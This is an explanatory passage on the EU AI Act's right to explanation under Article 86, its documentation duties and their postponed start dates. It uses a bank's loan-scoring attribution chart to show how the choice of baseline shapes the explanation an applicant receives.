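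Attribution fits the points on interpreting outputs better. If a bank's software shows loan officers a chart of which inputs raised or lowered a score, the chart is a technical measure of this kind. The provider could document the chart's baseline and other settings, along with tests of whether different settings would change the conclusions drawn from it. Annex IV does not explicitly require such tests, but Article 11 lets the Commission amend the annex in light of technical progress, so it could add this requirement without a new act of Parliament.

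The European Commission's text of *Article 86* sets out the deployer's duty. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system in one of the areas listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right has exceptions under EU and national law, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

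The two duties have different start dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the documentation duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which starts on 2 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's page on *Article 86*.

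In practice, the right to an explanation may have little effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, the exemption covers Article 86 as well as the documentation duty.

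An attribution could supply part of an Article 86 explanation. Suppose the bank refuses the loan applicant from the earlier example. If the baseline is an empty form, the bank could truthfully write that the applicant's income raised the score by 10 points. If the baseline is the average approved applicant, it would write that income lowered the score by 6 points and credit history raised it by 3. The second explanation is far more useful to someone who wants to know why they did worse than successful applicants. The European consumer organization BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that Article 86 explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, and this requirement also favors the second explanation.

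Article 86 doesn't specify a baseline, so a bank could choose whichever one makes a refusal hardest to dispute. The bank would find this harder if it had to fix the baseline in advance, use it for every applicant and name it in the letter. Even then, the attribution would explain only the score, so the bank would still have to tell the applicant how much the score counted, what else it considered and whether a loan officer could have overruled the model.
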